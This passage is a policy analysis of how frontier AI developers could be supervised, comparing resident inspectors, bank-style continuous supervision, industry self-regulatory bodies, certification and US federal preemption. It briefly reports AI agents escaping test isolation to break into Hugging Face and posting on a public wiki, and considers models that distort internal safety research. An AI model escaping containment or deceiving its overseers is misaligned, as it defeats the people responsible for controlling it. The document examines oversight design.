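Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss serious problems, however. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors, and its records from 2000 included photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but the NRC did not follow them up. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about inspections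 of the lid.

Nobody can examine the lid closely while the reactor is running, so inspectors depended on the operator's account of the part that was failing. Inspectors at an AI company would have the same problem with anything they could see only through the company's dashboards. They would need access to the underlying logs and enough technical skill to know which ones to open.

### Continuous supervision and Hungary's proposal

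Permanent offices are only one form of close oversight. In an essay on supervising AI companies, Bennett argues for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a team of officials follows one company all the time, much like the teams assigned to large banks. Bennett thinks the team could do most of this remotely and visit for sensitive work such as examining a model's weights.

Predictable checks are weak because a company that knows exactly what it must report can learn to produce good reports without becoming safer. They can also miss serious risks that arise between releases, during internal use. A supervisory team that knew Larkfield well could ask the risk officer, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", and would probably notice that the officer had not read the results. Such supervision is expensive, but Bennett considers it affordable because only three to six US companies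 work at the frontier.

Some people want officials or their representatives on site at AI companies. Leicht proposes that a few people from an outside organisation read a company's internal messages and logs, talk to its executives and "sit in the cafeteria". In 2026 Hungary proposed placing EU teams inside AI companies. The AI Act does not expressly provide for a permanent presence, so a compulsory scheme would probably need new legislation, but a company could volunteer to host a team.

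The objection on cost is weaker than it sounds. Twenty officials at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in in a little over an hour. The company could cover this through a fee. Finding the people would be much harder. Teams of 20 at five companies would need 100 specialists, more than twice the size of the AI Office's whole safety team in the summer of 2026. Fortune reported that the EU was expanding the office in July, but it would compete for staff with the companies it supervises.

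A more serious objection is that every official with access to a model's weights or training methods is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Bennett proposes that officials examine weights on the company's premises and never take a copy away. That may not be enough for an EU team at an American company, because US export controls can restrict what foreign nationals are allowed to see. There is also a reasonable complaint, familiar from banking, that the public could not judge whether a team working in confidence was doing its job.

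Bennett concedes that close supervision makes regulatory capture worse, meaning that officials come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. Officials may hope for a well-paid job at the company, or come to see things as its staff do. The remedies used for banks include moving supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before joining a company they supervised, and having other officials review their work. But a supervisor who moves takes years of knowledge with them, and a long wait could put off the engineers an authority needs, since AI companies pay far more than governments do.

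A resident team could also give a company credibility it had not earned. Larkfield might tell customers that EU inspectors work in its building, even if the team had three people and no access to the logs. An authority that stations staff inside a company should publish what they are allowed to see and how often the company has refused their requests.

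## Choosing who supervises and with what powers

A legislature that wants officials to read a developer's logs or sit in on its meetings has to decide who employs those officials and how they may use what they learn. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Wills makes the fullest argument for giving public officials both access and broad powers.

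### Wills's argument

Wills argues that the risks of frontier AI are uncertain and that fixed rules would soon become outdated. Wills also argues that officials can learn enough only with access to the companies, and that this access is useful only if officials have discretion to act on what they find.

Under his scheme, the law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would read regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them, and observe internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good practice among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence, which it would need much as a bank needs a charter.

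The risks are uncertain, and Wills calls the most serious ones speculative, though the break-ins of summer 2026 made one of those much less speculative. Once a danger has appeared, a legislature can write an ordinary rule against it, such as a duty to stop a test when its isolation fails. Uncertainty is a better argument for supervision when nobody can yet describe a danger well enough to prohibit it.

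Some rules age quickly, as compute thresholds did once reasoning models arrived, but a duty to keep test logs or to name the person who approves a release could last for decades. An agency can also revise its own rules, as DIGIT will be able to. Ageing is therefore a good reason to let somebody update the details quickly, but it does not show that officials need discretion in each case.

The case for access is stronger. Outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki without special access, but only because the agents had left thousands of public posts. A model that distorted safety research inside a company would leave nothing for outsiders to find. But access does not guarantee understanding. OpenAI's engineers could see everything on their own network, yet *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that about two months passed between the first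 signs of trouble and an audit that established what they meant.

Wills's last premise combines discretion over what officials ask for with discretion over how they respond. Officials who want more than the standard report must choose what to ask for, so access requires the first kind. It doesn't require the second, because a law could let officials ask for anything and still fix the response in advance. Wills prefers to leave the response open so that officials can begin with informal advice and companies that cooperate can expect lighter treatment.

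The same freedom allows officials to do nothing. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access and discretion but acted too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues add the example of Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor expressed concerns for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A sensible compromise would leave officials free to choose their questions and milder responses, but require them to issue a written decision, with reasons, whenever a developer crosses a serious threshold.

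In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills recommends supervising an industry only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the objective. The first condition is the hardest to prove. California's disclosure law is less than a year old and New York's has not taken effect, so nobody can yet show that disclosure has failed.

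Supervisors need a clear objective. Tarullo (2026) observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. As a result, people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervision, and it is hard to tell whether supervisors are doing well. A law that only required an AI supervisor to "reduce catastrophic risk" would have the same defect. A legislature could instead set concrete goals, for example that a criminal gang with a budget of €1 million should not be able to steal a frontier model's weights.

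### Objections and replies

Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that can pay them far more. He says governments can respond to the pay gap by offering talented people public service and real decision-making power. In his longer article, he also borrows safeguards from banking, which Bennett quotes, including examining one subject across several companies, dividing responsibility among overlapping agencies, hiring people with different outlooks and appointing a devil's advocate. Some of these would work less well for five developers than for thousands of banks, and overlapping agencies would compete for the same few engineers. Appointing a devil's advocate would take few staff, since one official could write the best case against leaving a model on sale and a colleague would have to answer it.

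Discretion can also be arbitrary, and companies may not know in advance how to comply. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) worries that a government could use safety reports to spy on a company's capabilities, force it to help the intelligence services, or punish it for falling out of political favour. He proposes legal limits on how officials may use the reports, court review, and an expiry date, so that the system continues only if the legislature renews it.

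Wills relies on careful design and good hiring here, but he could reply better by pointing to recent events. Thomas (2026) recalls in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model after release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. US developers are therefore already subject to official discretion, and a supervision law could at least add written standards and a right of appeal. The law would also need to limit the older powers, or companies would face those powers as well as the new supervision.

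A supervisor's remit can also grow so wide that the supervisor has little time for the worst risks. Wills would confine it to the most capable systems and the most serious dangers, and leave other problems to other regulators. The EU's small supervisory office already has a wider remit than that, since it also handles threats to fundamental rights.

Finally, officials who hold a company's secrets become a target for thieves. Wills rightly replies that supervisors will need robust security, but they may not achieve it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 20 million people from its personnel agency. That breach strengthens the case for examining weights only on a company's premises.

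### Where banking fails as a model

Bank supervisors can start from numbers that everyone in the industry accepts, such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a bad period. Bennett, who gives this example, notes that there is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI model and thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. It also makes flexible supervision harder to do well, because an official who wants to object to a release has no agreed measure to cite.

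Mehta tries to supply the missing numbers for models that companies use internally. His main measure, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A higher score would bring stricter controls, such as more testing, tighter network isolation and extra audits.

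Suppose a research model has C = 2 × 10^26, A = 0.9 and, because it runs in an isolated test environment, R = 0.02. It scores 3.6 × 10^24. A weaker model that staff use throughout the company, with C = 10^26, A = 0.5 and R = 0.8, scores 4 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. Yet most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an isolated research model. The formula would have rated it fairly harmless because everyone believed the isolation worked.

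Mehta anticipates part of this problem. He would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed and set a minimum value of R for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.1, the research model would score 1.8 × 10^25, still less than half the weaker model's score. Officials would also have to learn that the reach had changed, which took OpenAI weeks.

Mehta's measure of testing is more promising. It counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model, adjusted for their independence and access. With his illustrative multipliers, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only send the model ordinary requests count as 200, while 300 hours by independent testers who can examine the model's weights count as 300. The measure would stop a company from presenting a long, shallow test as a thorough one, though it does not show that a model is safe.

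Companies would try to improve their scores without reducing the danger, as banks have done. The Basel standards, which are international bank rules, require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk. Some chose assumptions that made their risk look lower, so the latest standards set a floor. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at 100 and the bank's own model puts them at 50, the bank must use 72.5. Mehta proposes a standard scoring table for AI as well, with both the standard score and the company's own score disclosed. But the bank rule works because auditors can check what a bank owns, and nobody can count a model's abilities in the same way.

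Banks also have long records of losses, so a supervisor can compare a bank's forecast with how similar loans performed over several decades. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and supervisors should not wait for one. Near misses could supply some of the data, but Mehta notes that AI capabilities change within weeks or months while credit cycles last for years, so the lessons may not stay valid for long.

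The public's stake in frontier AI developers also differs from its stake in banks. Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe bank supervision as shared risk management, in which bankers handle everyday risks and the government, which stands behind the banking system, keeps control of the risk that remains. The government insures deposits and can lend to banks in trouble, so it has its own money at stake and can withhold support that banks value. A frontier developer needs neither service. Mehta adds that no emergency loan could undo the spread of a misaligned model.

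The public would still bear much of the cost of an AI catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. This justifies public oversight, but officials would have no leverage over developers unless a legislature created it. Wills would create it by prohibiting unsupervised training, while *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes offering developers protection from lawsuits.

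Bank supervisors also rely heavily on banks' own controls. A May 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) discusses this approach as "meta-regulation". The approach assumes that a company's managers know what good controls are. Bank managers mostly do, but researchers at the leading AI companies have said publicly that the science of controlling their systems is inadequate.

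One idea from banking does transfer well. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began macroprudential supervision, which means looking for risks that build up across many banks at once. Mehta would have a central office compare reports from all the developers and watch for patterns that no single developer can see, such as the same jailbreak working on two companies' models. An office could start now without any of the disputed scores, although in the United States it would at first depend on voluntary reports.

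### Supervision by contract

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman promised the same first step for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but argue that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, then act if the bank ignores it. An evaluator who has only access and a right to publish cannot issue orders or enforce them.

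One proposal would add the missing powers by contract. Several developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to employ a team inside each company. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. It could also stop training runs above a set amount of compute, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox.

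Banking provides a precedent for industry supervision that preceded legislation. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. They hope that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers will insist on supervision, and they would activate the stops only once enough developers had signed. In the United States, competitors that agreed to halt one another's products might also need an exemption from antitrust law.

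Their smaller first step needs no agreement. A developer would publish who can stop a release, how long each model took to build, and how long independent reviewers took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose building takes four months and the review takes seven. A company that keeps to this pace will start training each new model before anyone has finished checking the last one. The figures would not show whether a model was safe, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, but a widening gap would be a useful warning. (Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.)

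### Four possible supervisors

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Separate from developers, but part of the European Commission | 36 staff in its evaluation unit before enforcement began; 60 outside advisers | Sent requests within three weeks of gaining its powers | EU budget |
| New York's DIGIT | Separate from developers, but under the governor | First full-time employee in September 2026; experienced financial examiners in the same department | Can write rules without a new statute | Charges on large developers |
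| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Independent majority on the board, but industry helps choose it | Can pay market wages and borrow staff from developers | Could write rules quickly, but needs an act of Congress first | Levy on computing, in Thomas's design |
| Opt-in certification | Private certifiers that developers choose | Can pay market wages | Certifiers could adapt quickly, but a legislature must authorise them first | Presumably fees from developers |

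The AI Office has the clearest legal powers of the four, but too few people to use them widely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in late July. If the safety chapter of the EU's code covers the expected five to 15 companies, the unit has two to seven evaluators for each. According to Bennett, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank groups in 2014.

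DIGIT is starting from much less. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, Spangler reports. His background suits setting up registration and reporting, but somebody else will have to judge developers' cyber tests. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, so its staff have colleagues who know how to examine companies and protect their confidential information. DIGIT must also publish annual reports on frontier model safety and recommend changes to the RAISE Act, so it could ask the legislature for the document-request power it lacks.

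Pay is a problem for both offices. Thomas puts the cost of a very good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, while the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale is a little under $200,000. Public offices can still recruit people who care about the work or want a few years of government experience, but they will find it harder to keep a whole team for a decade.

### An industry body under a government agency

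Thomas believes a self-regulatory organisation could solve the pay problem. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas first proposed an AI version in April 2026, in *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, to bind every developer to the same rules.

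In June Google published a plan for such a body, which it called a FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Congress has not created any of these bodies.

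Thomas's July design includes details that the other plans mostly omit. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups. In April Thomas proposed giving each company its own seat, but he now wants developers to elect their representatives, to make it harder for any one company to push through rules that favour it alone.

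The supervising agency would approve every rule. If the organisation failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could impose its own. Models would have to pass safety tests before release or internal use, so this would be a form of licensing, despite the industry's role. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then the agency, and finally a federal court. Thomas would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, rather than the SEC, which lacks the technical staff and security clearances.

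Money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power. A technical staff of 100 at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A levy of 0.1% on those deals would raise up to $517 million over their lifetime, enough to pay the staff for about five years.

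Critics fear that industry would capture such a body. Thomas replies that developers want their rivals scrutinised, since each rule costs some companies more than others. That is true of rules that affect companies unequally, but easy tests would save every developer money, so none would have a reason to complain. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body would have only a handful, whose executives could easily agree on a common position. The independent majority and the agency's power to write rules would therefore protect against capture far more than rivalry would.

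Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but says it never has. That is true of the full set, but Congress has given one bank supervisor, the OCC, fees from the industry and its own pay scale. A public AI regulator with both would still pay well below $1 million, but it would be much better placed than an office that pays ordinary government salaries.

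### Certification that developers choose

Ball wants private bodies to supervise developers and participation to be voluntary. A government commission would license several private organisations with technical credibility and independence from industry. Each would publish safety and security standards and annually audit the developers it certifies. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate.

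Ball argues that juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first AI safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. He compares AI to the telephone network, since people cheated by a fraudster over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Several certifiers would let different methods compete, which is attractive when nobody knows which method is best.

The certifiers would also compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it is to be lenient. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the government audit the certifiers, with the power to revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. That would require officials who can recognise a bad audit, so the shortage of public expertise would remain, though it would be smaller. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses a related design called regulatory markets. Mehta explains that in this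 design the government sets the outcomes that competing private regulators must achieve, which leaves them less room to compete by lowering standards.

The protection from lawsuits is also poorly matched to the incidents of 2026. It covers misuse by other people, and Ball agrees that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escapes during a test and harms strangers. A developer worried about such an accident would gain little from a certificate. A developer that expected few lawsuits, or disliked outsiders looking at its work, could stay out of the scheme.

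### The legal limits in the United States

The federal government briefly had a mandatory reporting system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025 and adopted what Koonin (2026) describes as a "light touch" approach. California and New York kept the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

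The duty disappeared easily because no statute required it. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act again, this time to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers until Congress creates a permanent body. This approach would be as quick for the next president to end as it would be to start.

Self-regulatory organisations also face a constitutional limit. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps real control. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the national horse racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change the authority's rules, and Congress then gave the FTC that power. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If an AI body ordered a developer to withdraw a model, a government agency would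 probably have to review the order first, which could be slow in an emergency.

The agency in charge would not be politically independent either. Thomas writes that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas therefore relies on the private board for independence. A court might object to this arrangement too, since a board with enough power to stop a frontier model begins to look like part of the government.

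### Federal law against state law

State legislators introduced about 370 AI measures in 2026, according to Koonin. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress could override state laws much more reliably.

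In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft in September would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

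*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, supports a federal framework only if it replaces the state laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that federal law should set a minimum that states can add to. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government, not the companies.

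Whether a federal law should override state laws should depend on what it contains. If it created a supervisor that could demand documents and stop a release, developers could reasonably ask to stop sending separate summaries to California and New York. If it required only disclosure, overriding the states could close DIGIT before it had examined anything. Even a three-year override would do the office lasting damage, since it would have no reason to hire and its few experts would leave.

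Other proposals are less specific about the states or take a narrower approach. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that the FTC would enforce. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles in October. They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that she wants the federal government to take part in testing.

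Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have their own bill, which Congress has not passed. In an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending then.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so Cantwell is likely to chair the Commerce Committee. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Committees can act sooner because they can hold hearings and subpoena a developer's documents without the president's agreement. The law firm WilmerHale expects them to do both.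 A committee could use a subpoena to find out what happened in a particular incident, but it could not follow a developer's models from month to month.
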